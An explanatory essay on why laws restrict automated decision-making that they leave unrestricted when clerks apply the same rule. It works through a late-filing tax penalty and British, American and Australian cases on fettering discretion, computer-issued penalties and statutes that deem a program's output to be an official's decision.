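# Why law treats a machine applying a rule differently from a clerk applying it

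## The same rule applied by a clerk and by a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa, how much benefit to pay or when to send a fine. Many laws place restrictions on it that they do not place on officials and office workers who do the same job by hand. In the European Union, for example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU privacy law, limits significant decisions that software makes about a person on its own. Other governments have taken a similar position, at least in their guidelines on AI ethics. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have, like the EU, endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important decisions that algorithms make.

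Much of the worry behind such measures is about software that predicts or judges, but some of the measures can also cover software that only applies a rule people wrote beforehand. A clerk, meaning a person in government or a company whose job is to apply a rule set by someone else, may apply that rule to the same facts and get the same answer. The law then restricts the program but not the clerk. A small case makes it easier to discuss whether anything justifies the difference.

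### The late tax return

Suppose a tax authority charges £100 whenever a tax return arrives after 31 January. A taxpayer goes into hospital on 28 January with appendicitis, comes home on 6 February and files her return on 9 February. She adds a line about the hospital in the box for additional information.

The taxpayer is invented, but the rule is close to a real one. Under the *Finance Act 2009, Schedule 55*, a British taxpayer who misses the filing date is liable to a £100 penalty, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), "must" assess it and notify her. *Missed self assessment deadline* (2026), an advice page from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), gives HMRC's estimate that 1 million people missed the 31 January 2026 deadline, while about 11.5 million returns came in on time. *Self-assessment penalties* (Grant, 2026) explains that the £100 penalty still applies to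 most taxpayers for 2025-26 and 2026-27. From April 2027 a points system replaces it, and someone who files once a year will owe £200 on reaching two points.

A clerk handling the return by hand compares two dates, finds the return nine days late and prepares a £100 notice. He also has the whole return in front of him, so he may read the line about the hospital. If the rule has no exception for illness, he still has to charge the taxpayer, but he can ask a supervisor, ring her or enclose a leaflet on appeals. He can also do things he should not, such as falsely recording that the return arrived on time.

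British law makes an exception if the taxpayer satisfies HMRC, or a tribunal on appeal, that she had a reasonable excuse. HMRC's public list of *Reasonable excuses* includes an unexpected stay in hospital that kept someone from dealing with their tax affairs. A clerk with power to apply the exception must therefore find out more than whether she was in hospital. In *CH160500*, a page of HMRC's staff handbook, a man who knows that he needs hip surgery within a couple of months would normally have no excuse, since he could have made arrangements, while a woman who has a sudden stroke would have one. Appendicitis looks more like the stroke. The clerk must also ask whether the taxpayer filed without unreasonable delay once the excuse had ended, and she filed within three days, when HMRC gives its staff 14 days as a guide.

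A fixed-rule program is software that applies conditions people wrote in advance and always gives the same output for the same input. If such a program replaces the clerk, the £100 rule needs only one condition. The program issues a penalty if the date of receipt is later than 31 January. The line about the hospital may be in the same database, but no instruction refers to it, so it does not affect the result. The taxpayer can appeal afterwards if she knows about appeals and is well enough to write one. A member of staff then considers the hospital stay for the first time. HMRC's *SAM10090*, a manual for staff who handle such appeals, gives the example of a blind man whose agent fell ill shortly before the filing date. He receives a £100 penalty, which HMRC cancels on appeal.

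The program's designers could deal with some of this at the start by adding a box to tick for an unexpected hospital stay, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as unexpected and whether to believe everyone who ticks the box. Under German law, a taxpayer can instead use a special section of the tax declaration to take the case out of full automation and bring in an official (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026, *Germany*).

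Many offices put a person between the program and the taxpayer. The program prepares the £100 notice and a clerk clicks "approve". What the clerk can notice depends on his screen and his workload. If the screen shows a name, two dates and a button, he has only the information the program had. If he can open the return, has time to read it and has the power to stop the notice, he is in the same position as a clerk who works by hand. The report *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared, because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the individual case. The taxpayer cannot tell from her notice whether the clerk examined her case or only clicked the button.

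Finally, the authority might hand the work to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions to complete a task with limited human direction. Suppose the agent has the written staff manual, access to the returns and the power to issue or withhold penalties. Its input now includes the line about the hospital. The agent could connect that line with the manual's passage on sudden illness, write to the taxpayer for a discharge letter, drop the charge or pass the case to a person. Its behaviour is also harder to predict than the date check's, because nobody wrote a condition linking her sentence to an outcome. The result might have been different if she had described the same illness in other words.

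A real manual would leave a lot for the agent to decide. HMRC tells its staff that the law doesn't define a reasonable excuse, and HMRC's *CH160300* warns them that its examples "are not model answers", even for situations that look similar. A clerk has to make the same decisions, using whatever experience and common sense he has.

An authority that finds this too risky might let the agent only summarise each return and leave the penalty to a clerk. But the agent may still be making part of the decision. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the newsletter writer benjosaur discusses software that picks out the main themes in written responses used for policymaking, and argues that choosing the themes loses information and that automating this step takes part of the final decision away from people. Similarly, a summary that reads "late, cites health reasons" does not distinguish appendicitis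 from a planned hip operation.

### Kinds of decision and kinds of software

Lawyers separate decisions by how much choice the law leaves. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. A British tax return that arrives late without excuse, for example, incurs a £100 penalty whether or not an official thinks the charge is a good idea. In a discretionary decision, the law lets the decision-maker choose between outcomes. Once a British tax return is more than three months late, a further penalty of £10 a day for up to 90 days is payable only if HMRC decides to charge it. An official who treats such a choice as already settled by a policy makes a legal error known as fettering discretion.

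Some bound decisions are unsuited to machines, because the law can fix an outcome in words that take judgment to apply. For example, a taxpayer with a reasonable excuse owes nothing, and HMRC has no choice about that, but somebody must still decide what is reasonable. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the same difficulty in German law, where a phrase such as "prevailing public interest" can lead to a bound decision that an algorithm cannot work out. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) goes further, finding that most administrative procedures in Spain require some interpretation of the rules even when the law leaves no discretion. One exception it gives is checking whether a university teacher has completed five years of active service.

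The hospital stay therefore raises up to three decisions in British law. The first, whether the return was late, is bound and mechanical. The second, whether she had a reasonable excuse, is bound but needs judgment. If the excuse fails, HMRC may still reduce the penalty "because of special circumstances", and that decision is discretionary. The fixed-rule program in the example only compares the dates.

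People wrote the rule in the date check, whereas a learned model derives its rule from past data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe an email filter that learns to recognise spam from messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends partly on this distinction, because its definition of an AI system excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The £100 date check appears to fall outside that definition.

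Profiling is a separate idea. It means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *What is ADM?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the example of an insurer whose system analyses drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe and sets the premium to match. The date check is not profiling, because it establishes that a return came late without drawing any conclusion about what sort of person sent it. A model that predicted which taxpayers would be late next year would be profiling them, whatever the tax authority then did with the prediction.

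### Turing's human computer

One of the oldest and clearest statements that a clerk and a machine can be equivalent is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). At the time, a "computer" could still be a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing used that person to explain the new digital machines. The human computer works from a book of rules, and "he has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". His employer changes the book when he starts a new job, and he has as much paper as he needs.

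Turing then compared the machine to the man. The machine's store corresponds to the man's paper, including the paper the rules are written on. An executive unit performs individual operations, such as a multiplication, and a control makes sure the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, if a certain position in the store contains 0, the machine jumps to a particular instruction, and otherwise it continues with the next. The £100 rule has the same form, but it compares dates instead of testing for 0. Turing told his readers to accept as fact that such machines could "mimic the actions of a human computer very closely".

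Turing was writing about calculation and made no claim about law. But a clerk who applies the £100 rule with no power to make exceptions is very nearly his human computer. Anyone who wants the law to treat the clerk and the program differently therefore has to explain what Turing's comparison leaves out.

Turing writes that the human computer has no authority to deviate from his rules, whereas the machine is unable to deviate because its control "is so constructed that this necessarily happens". A clerk obeys because it is his job. He could still read the line about the hospital and put the file aside, and he might be disciplined or thanked for it.

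Turing's account of how people would write programs offers a second clue. He admitted that the book of rules is a convenient fiction, since real human computers remember what they have to do. To make a machine imitate one, the programmer asks him how he does the work and translates the answer into instructions. A tax clerk asked how he deals with late returns will probably say that he compares the dates. He may not think to add that he rings people who write from hospital. If he leaves that out, a program that matches his description perfectly will still differ from the way he works.

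### The puzzle

Under the rule, the result is £100 if the date of receipt falls after 31 January and nothing otherwise. Suppose that the clerk and the program produce the same result for every possible date. Then the inputs, the rule and the outputs are all identical, so any legal difference between the two must rest on something else.

The puzzle is hard only if the clerk and the program agree for every possible *x*. If they agreed on one return but would disagree on the next, such disagreements could explain why the law treats them differently.

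This question is also narrower than the usual debate about a right to a human decision. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) recounts how the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for such a right, found each of them inadequate, and proposed instead a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers motives ranging from accuracy to individual dignity and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. Both scholars were considering modern AI. Two of the most common complaints about AI do not apply to a date check, which has no training data that could carry old prejudices and only one condition, which anyone can read.

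The "something else" may be what the clerk could have done. Even a clerk who had to charge the £100 might have noticed the hospital line and told somebody, which the date check could not do. How much this matters depends on how often clerks do it. Relevant evidence includes experiments that give people and programs the same written rule, and records of how often human reviewers change a machine's output.

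Another candidate explanation is who answers for the result. A clerk has a name and a superior and can explain himself to a tribunal, but a program has none of this, so the law needs a rule of attribution to settle whose act the machine's output is. Draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, shows that this can be awkward. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* describes a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the others. The ICO treats that decision as the human's. But it also counts issuing a penalty as a decision with legal effect, and does not accept merely designing a system as meaningful human involvement. An automatic £100 penalty therefore fits two descriptions, as a decision a human made in advance and as a decision with legal effect made without meaningful human involvement. The evidence on this explanation comes mainly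 from statutes and judgments, supplemented by surveys of how people judge human and machine decisions.

The last is how many people the decision reaches. The ICO warns that errors in automated processes can scale quickly. In an invented example, if one in every hundred of the million late filers had an unexpected hospital stay, a program without a condition for hospital stays would wrongly send 10,000 notices, perhaps in one night. A clerk who ignored the same excuse and handled 20,000 late returns a year would wrongly send 200. But if the clerks' manual omitted the excuse, fifty clerks following it would send the same 10,000 by the end of the year. Scale therefore counts against the machine only if some clerks would have departed from a bad rule, or if their slowness would have given someone time to spot the mistake. Field comparisons of officials and machines enforcing one rule, together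 with administrative records of errors and corrections, could show whether either happens.

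## Court rulings on officials who apply a policy without exception

Turing's human computer had no authority to deviate from his book of rules, but many public officials do have such authority. For more than a century, British judges have warned officials with discretionary powers against applying a policy so rigidly that nothing an applicant could say would make a difference. This rule against fettering discretion grew out of disputes about wharves, gravel pits and gas cylinders, all involving human decision-makers.

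A statute gives an authority a choice, usually by providing that it "may" do something. The authority then adopts a policy on how it will normally choose. This is lawful, and hard to avoid when thousands of people apply. The authority makes an error if it refuses to consider a reason someone offers for departing from the policy.

HMRC can reduce the £100 penalty for the taxpayer with appendicitis because of special circumstances, and it could lawfully give its staff a list of what normally counts as special. If the staff then threw away every letter that raised a circumstance not on the list, they would be fettering HMRC's discretion. They would act lawfully if they read her letter, found nothing special in it and left the penalty as it was.

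### Wharves, gas cylinders and gravel

The classic statement comes from *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919). Kynoch owned land beside the Thames and needed the Port of London Authority's permission to build a deep-water wharf there. The authority refused, saying that Parliament had given it the job of providing such facilities. The court upheld the refusal because the authority had fully considered the application on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes contrasted two kinds of authority. One tells the applicant its policy, hears him, and refuses "unless there is something exceptional in his case". The other has resolved not to hear any application of a particular kind, whoever makes it. Bankes found nothing wrong with the first, so long as the reasons for the policy were legitimate.

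Half a century later, in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide how precise a policy could be. A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20% of the cost, and the Board decided not to pay for any single item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders at about £20 each. At the normal rate, the grant would have been at least £800,000. The Board had told the company, in a letter about other equipment, that the limit applied "in this case, as in all others".

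The company failed to overturn the limit, even though the limit sounds like the £100 date check. Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He had no objection to this as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority did not have to hold an oral hearing. It was enough that the Board's officers had carefully considered everything British Oxygen put to them.

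Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. He thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" for the Board to consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy, although companies could still argue for a change of policy.

The rule therefore requires rather little, and it applies to the authority as a whole. On Lord Reid's reasoning, a junior clerk could apply the £25 limit to every form he handled, as long as any letter containing something new reached a colleague who could act on it.

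An official can also fetter a discretion by adopting someone else's decision. In *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland. The housing minister decided planning appeals, and his policy was to refuse permission for such land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, and the company's appeal failed. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague make it.

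Officials may still rely on other people's work. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025), then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites *Lavender* for the difference between taking advice on a decision and letting someone else dictate it. In the later case of *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005), a public auditor planned to use another body's assessment of a council's performance. The auditor could do so where the other body had the appropriate skills.

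### The Home Office and the wrong form

The most detailed recent restatement is the Court of Appeal's *R (Hippolyte) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Jeanell Hippolyte came to Britain from St Lucia in August 2000, aged 17. Her father had arrived in 1956. Under the Windrush Scheme, which the Home Office set up in 2018 for long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children, she could have obtained permission to stay permanently if she had lived in Britain continuously since her arrival. But she had gone back to St Lucia after her studies because, on her account, a Home Office letter had led her to believe she had no right to remain. By the time of the case, she had been living in Britain since August 2020 with two sons who were born there, and seven of her siblings and half-siblings were British citizens.

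The Immigration Act 1971 gives the Home Secretary a wide power to let people stay even when they meet no published criteria. Hippolyte's lawyers asked the Home Secretary to use it. Officials replied in May 2023 that they had not thought it right to use the discretion "as mandatory requirements have not been met". Lord Justice Singh's judgment depended on the word "as". The officials had given Hippolyte's failure to meet the criteria as their reason for not using the discretion, which exists to deal with people who fail to meet them. They had therefore never exercised it. A fixed-rule program containing only the scheme's conditions would have refused her for the same reason.

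The Home Office's main argument was that she had used the wrong form. Its policy on leave outside the immigration rules told applicants to choose the form closest to their circumstances and to pay the fee, and it described such leave as a rare concession on compassionate grounds. The court found that the Windrush form, which is free, was the closest one. It also held that a department may have a policy on how people should apply, but must not apply that policy inflexibly. Singh imagined an authority that accepted requests only online and ignored a letter from someone without a computer. The Home Office also could not limit in advance the kinds of reason it would consider, because there were "no factors that the Secretary of State can close her ears to".

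A policy can still be written in absolute terms. Singh followed earlier authority that the test is whether the decision-maker would consider an exception in practice, regardless of the policy's wording. A manual that reads "no exceptions" may therefore be lawful if the office does make them, and officials may never read requests for exceptions even where their manual has a generous clause allowing them.

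Hippolyte won the right to have someone consider her request, but Singh stressed that the Home Office might well refuse her again.

### Participation or accuracy?

Officials must listen even to someone who will probably lose, and the usual explanation is that listening improves decisions. A policy uses simple facts to stand in for what the authority cares about, and those facts are sometimes misleading. The High Court judge in Hippolyte's case had described continuous residence as a proxy for strong ties to the United Kingdom. Hippolyte argued that she had the ties without the residence.

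The legal scholar Adam Perry, who calls the doctrine the flexibility rule, argued in 2017 that this explanation is mistaken. In his view, the rule matters because it lets people participate in decisions about themselves. He concluded that it should also cover policies on powers that do not come from a statute, such as the royal prerogative.

The two explanations lead to different results when officials are bad at making exceptions. Suppose a policy gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100, and clerks who are free to depart from it correct two of the five errors but get four of the other 95 cases wrong. Flexibility then reduces the number of right answers from 95 to 93, so anyone who cares only about accuracy should forbid it, but someone who values participation could still want the clerks to listen.

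Perry's explanation fits much of what the judges did. In *British Oxygen*, they checked whether the officers had considered the company's arguments, not whether £25 was the right limit. In *Hippolyte*, Singh emphasised that "a real human being" was applying, and he sent the case back without predicting that she would get a better result.

But the law protects participation only within limits. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 generally requires a court to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. The High Court had rejected Hippolyte's claim on that ground. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have decided, and because judges should be especially careful about guessing when nobody has exercised the discretion. If the Home Office had proved that her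 arguments were hopeless, she would probably have had no remedy for its refusal to listen. The better reading is that the courts value participation for itself but Parliament has limited how far they may go to enforce it, since section 31(2A) is hard to explain if participation is all that matters.

Consistency is a reason to refuse exceptions. If two people have the same income, the same illness and the same late return, it seems unfair for only one to pay a penalty because her clerk was stricter. Viscount Dilhorne used a version of this argument against British Oxygen. The company said it bought so many cylinders that the price of each one should not matter. He replied that a firm buying thousands of cylinders would then get a grant while a firm buying a few of the same cylinders would not, and that Parliament could not have intended this.

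English law gives consistency some weight. An authority that ignores its own policy may lose in court for that reason, and Sales notes that people sometimes have a right to a decision in line with the published policy. However, he reports that the Supreme Court has declined to make equal treatment a free-standing principle of administrative law, and he quotes an older ruling that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". Officials therefore need a reason to depart from a policy, but they must also be willing to consider arguments for an exception.

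These demands are compatible in principle, because an authority can listen to everybody and give the same exception to everyone with the same reason. In practice, some people are better at being heard. Hippolyte had the support of a bishop from the National Windrush Organisation on her first application and of solicitors on her second. Someone with equally strong ties who accepted the first refusal would have received only what the policy provided. A rule that protects participation helps people most when they know they can participate, a disadvantage that a rigid policy avoids.

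### The American disability grid

American law allows an agency to settle more in advance. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a claim for disability benefits from Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure. Under the statute, her entitlement depended on whether she could still do other work that existed in the national economy. Officials had once called vocational experts to give evidence about such jobs in each case. In 1978 the agency replaced much of that evidence with a published grid. An official makes findings about the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looks up the combination in the grid, which directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled".

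The grid directed a finding of "not disabled" for Campbell. A court of appeals ruled that the agency should have identified particular jobs she could do and given her a chance to respond. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the number and types of jobs in the American economy do not vary from one claimant to the next, so the agency could determine them once, by regulation, instead of at every hearing.

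The grid is close to a fixed-rule program on paper, because an official who has made the four findings has nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court accepted it partly because officials still made those findings for each claimant individually. Campbell could bring evidence about her back, and claimants could argue that the grid did not fit their case.

The contrast with Britain is limited, because much depends on how the authority made its rule. The American agency had issued the grid as a regulation after inviting public comment. Britain's Immigration Rules have a similar status, since the government must lay them before Parliament, which can reject them. In *Hippolyte*, the Court of Appeal repeated that the rule against fettering does not apply to the Immigration Rules, even where they are mandatory. It does apply to policies that a department writes for itself, and to the discretion that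 remains outside the Rules. In both countries, then, people may have their say when the rule is made instead of when an official applies it, although this would not have helped Hippolyte to explain her own circumstances.

### Putting the policy into software

The reasoning in these cases does not depend on whether the policy is on paper or in code. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that even a decision tree drawn by hand on paper can count as algorithmic decision-making, and that public authorities have often used such methods. An official who follows the tree and refuses to hear objections fetters his discretion, just as he would if he followed a program's output in the same way.

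The government won the British Oxygen case partly because its officials were willing to consider exceptions to their policy. Courts look for that willingness even when a policy is written as absolute. A fixed-rule program can make only the exceptions written into its conditions, so a person has to consider any others.

Sales similarly suggests, drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, that courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials are likely to need case-by-case discretion or a general policy is likely to need exceptions. He also cites Marion Oswald, who has written on algorithms and discretionary power, for the point that an applicant may always raise a relevant factor that the algorithm was not trained on, and that the human decision-maker must be prepared to consider it. Sales thinks it may be unlawful to run a system without a person's oversight where a statute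 gives that person discretion. He would allow software to sort cases and raise "red flags" for an official, provided that the official's oversight is more than token. He treats whether a computer may hold the power at all as a separate, prior question.

He groups together two very different kinds of software, systems that apply rigid criteria and systems that apply a single statistical model to every case. The difference hardly matters for this rule, because a learned model can also leave out the fact that should have changed the answer. He also sees an advantage in this rigidity, since a system that applies a policy uniformly can help achieve the consistency that courts increasingly value.

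*Lavender* also suggests that an official who always adopts a program's risk score may be in the housing minister's position, with the score in place of the agriculture minister's objection. The *Ealing* case suggests that this might be avoided if the authority has good reason to trust the source of an outside assessment, but the official would still have to be able to disagree with it.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, offers a more general theory, based on Canadian law. He argues that discretion is never exercised within an algorithm itself. Its designers make choices when they write it, and officials may make choices about its output, but the algorithm only carries out the meaning that people have already given it. Where the law requires discretion, the authority must therefore preserve it in the organisation around the software. He worries that authorities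 will fail to do so. Designers fix the policy without seeing its effects on applicants, while front-line staff who see those effects may leave responsibility to the system. An algorithm that condenses an application before an official reads it can also remove the detail that would have prompted an exception.

The first part of this theory is convincing for fixed-rule programs, but it does not distinguish them from printed manuals, which exercise no discretion either. McCann adds a reason to expect trouble in practice, because a clerk using a manual normally still has the application in front of him, while a program may take the application away from him.

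*Discretion restated* (2026), a note on *Hippolyte* by the law firm Capsticks, warns public authorities against letting a "computer says no" approach take over as they automate, although people wrote every refusal in that case.

### Decisions with no discretion to fetter

The argument is different for bound decisions. McCann gives the example of dog licences in Vancouver, where an owner who supplies the required information and pays the fee is entitled to a licence. He considers software unproblematic for these licences and for British Columbia's lottery for moose-hunting permits. But Vancouver's muzzle rules apply to dogs with a known tendency to attack without provocation, and he thinks deciding which dogs those are takes discretion and expertise.

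An official who makes exceptions when issuing dog licences breaks the law. If he refused a licence because he disliked the breed, a court could order him to issue it. A clerk who waived the £100 penalty out of sympathy, under a rule without exceptions, would likewise exceed his powers. The rule against fettering therefore gives no reason to treat the clerk differently from a program that compares the two dates. It also gives no reason to restrict a private company's software, because it applies only to public power. A shop may tell its staff to refuse every refund after 30 days without hearing the customer's reasons.

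Overlooking a reasonable excuse is a different mistake from fettering discretion. An official or program that doesn't take the taxpayer's hospital stay into account misapplies the statute, and this would be true even if HMRC had no discretion.

Many bound decisions are accompanied by a related discretionary power. The Immigration Rules can be mandatory while the Home Secretary keeps a power to act outside them, and the £100 penalty is mandatory while HMRC keeps a power to reduce it in special circumstances. A tax authority does not fetter any discretion by automating the comparison of dates. It would probably be acting unlawfully if it left no way for a taxpayer's letter to reach someone who could reduce the penalty, but the same would be true if clerks handled the penalties and threw such letters away.

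## Laws and rulings on whether a computer can take an official decision

Lord Sales treated the question of whether a computer can hold a discretionary power as separate and prior. A similar question arises for bound decisions, because most statutes give the decision to a person, such as a minister, a commissioner or "an officer". If a program produces the notice and nobody in the office has thought about the case, it is unclear whether that person has decided anything. A taxpayer in Australia lost a dispute over several hundred thousand dollars because of this uncertainty. Some taxpayers in Britain escaped penalties because of it, until Parliament changed the law.

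### The Australian tax letter

The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The law gave the Commissioner of Taxation discretion to do this, for example where special circumstances made it fair and reasonable. The request went to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in Hobart.

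The two men spoke by phone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank. Celantano's note recorded that the office wanted the tax of $821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Celantano then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters, one of hundreds that the office had. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location, and Celantano did not read it.

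The office agreed in its letter of 8 December 2014 to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and said this "payout figure" included estimated interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich's bank lent him money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. In late February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the request about interest. In May 2015 the office demanded another $344,604.90 and later explained that it had issued the letter in error. A final decision in May 2016 waived only a very small part of the interest.

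Pintarich argued that the tax office had no power to make the 2016 decision because its 2014 letter had already waived nearly all the interest. All three appeal judges agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody at the tax office had reached the conclusion it expressed. Celantano wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so large a sum, and he had not yet made up his mind about the request.

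The majority took this test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision shortly before new arguments arrived. The court had to decide whether he could still change it. He had clearly thought about the matter, so the court did not need to ask whether a decision can exist without any thought.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the refugee case was a poor guide for this reason. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the office's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a correct letter, got a wrong one back and signed it without checking, the letter would have bound the office. He saw no difference when a computer had produced the wrong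 text.

The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair and that people might be unable to rely on official letters, but they expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this because officials now depend so much on automated systems. He also pointed out that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

Pintarich therefore could not hold the tax office to its letter. The court also refused to let him argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on, because he had raised these points too late. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A senior tax official then told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

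The majority's test applies to people as well as machines, and it would seem to let an office disown a letter that a careless typist had got wrong. But the test is harder for a fully automated process to meet. A clerk who compares two dates and finds a return late has reached a conclusion, whereas nobody has reached one about the taxpayer when an automatic date check triggers a penalty. Taken literally, the test would mean that no fully automatic penalty is a decision, though the majority did not go that far. They were dealing with a discretionary power that an officer could use only if satisfied of certain things, and they accepted that their general statement might not suit every issue.

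### Penalties issued by computer in Britain

Khan Properties' company tax return was due by 31 March 2017 but arrived on 16 May, after HMRC had issued a late-filing penalty. The penalty notice named a department but no officer, although it contained the words "I attach". According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals first, held that a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC" had to assess the penalty. The notice also had to name that person so that the company would know where to send an appeal.

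The ruling depended on the wording of section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970. Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* quotes the section as allowing an authorised officer to set a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". A program has no opinion, but an officer would have had little to form one about here, because the law then fixed the basic penalty for a late company return at £100. The tribunal therefore required a person to make what was in substance a bound decision.

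HMRC lost again in the First-tier Tribunal in *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), where it had no evidence that an authorised officer had decided on penalties for three missing returns. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty* (2017) describes a 2016 appeal by a taxpayer named Donaldson, heard by more senior judges. They accepted that HMRC could decide, as a general policy, to penalise everyone more than three months late. They had considerable doubts about whether a computer programmed to follow the policy could give valid notice, but they did not have to settle the point.

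The Upper Tribunal's decision in *Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw* (2019) was more favourable to HMRC. It concerned the notice to file a tax return, without which there can be no penalty for filing late. The statute required "an officer of the Board" to give this notice. The tribunal held that the notice did not have to identify an individual officer. It was enough that an officer had authorised it, though HMRC had to prove this if the taxpayer disputed it.

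Parliament then removed the need for proof. Under section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, HMRC may do anything that tax law allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and its action has the same effect as if an officer had done it. Parliament provided that the section had always been in force, so it also covers earlier notices, except where a taxpayer had won on this point before 11 March 2020.

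The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) shows how much section 103 changed. Marano missed the deadline for his 2012-13 return and received the usual £100 penalty, followed by others, including one for £574,422 in 2017. To prove that it had issued the penalties properly, HMRC produced microfiche and computer records. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have authorised the programs, because the alternatives were that somebody had hacked the system or that it ran on an artificial intelligence "capable of deciding its own parameters". The Upper Tribunal called part of this reasoning speculation. No witness had explained what any officer did, and it was not even safe to assume that the computers belonged to HMRC. Without section 103, Marano would have won. The Court of Appeal confirmed that, under the section, HMRC did not need evidence that an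 officer was involved and had to show only that the notices were its own.

Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the judgment, said that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". The court did not decide whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. Both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers "which make decisions themselves". On that view, the date check for the £100 penalty does not decide anything, and the penalty is the act of the department that runs the check.

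A rule that a person must have thought about the case does not always protect the citizen. Khan Properties escaped a penalty because no person had made the decision, but the Australian tax office relied on the same requirement to avoid being bound by its own letter.

### Statutes that count the output as an official's decision

Legislatures commonly respond with a rule of attribution, and section 103 is a recent example. Lawyers call such a rule a deeming provision when it treats one thing as another. Britain already had a rule of attribution for welfare benefits. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a decision that belongs to the Secretary of State may be made by one of the minister's officers or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer is responsible for the computer but does not have to look at the claim.

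Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions. The minister is then "taken to have" made the program's decision. If the program was not working correctly, section 495B allows the minister to substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant.

Australia had 29 provisions of this kind in a 2017 count cited by Huggins, and 46 by 2024, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They complain that Parliament has added these provisions ad hoc, often without any safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which writes the government's bills, now gives federal drafters some common guidance in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). Under the note, a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs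 express authority in a statute. The statute should also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually a minister or the head of an agency.

A deeming provision prevents an office from denying that a decision exists merely because nobody thought about it. It might not have helped Pintarich, since Celantano was using the system to write a letter, not to decide about the interest. It also doesn't make the decision a good one. The minister who is "taken" to have refused a visa may never hear of the applicant. But ministers have long answered for decisions that clerks take in their names without telling them, so in this respect the law treats the program like a clerk.

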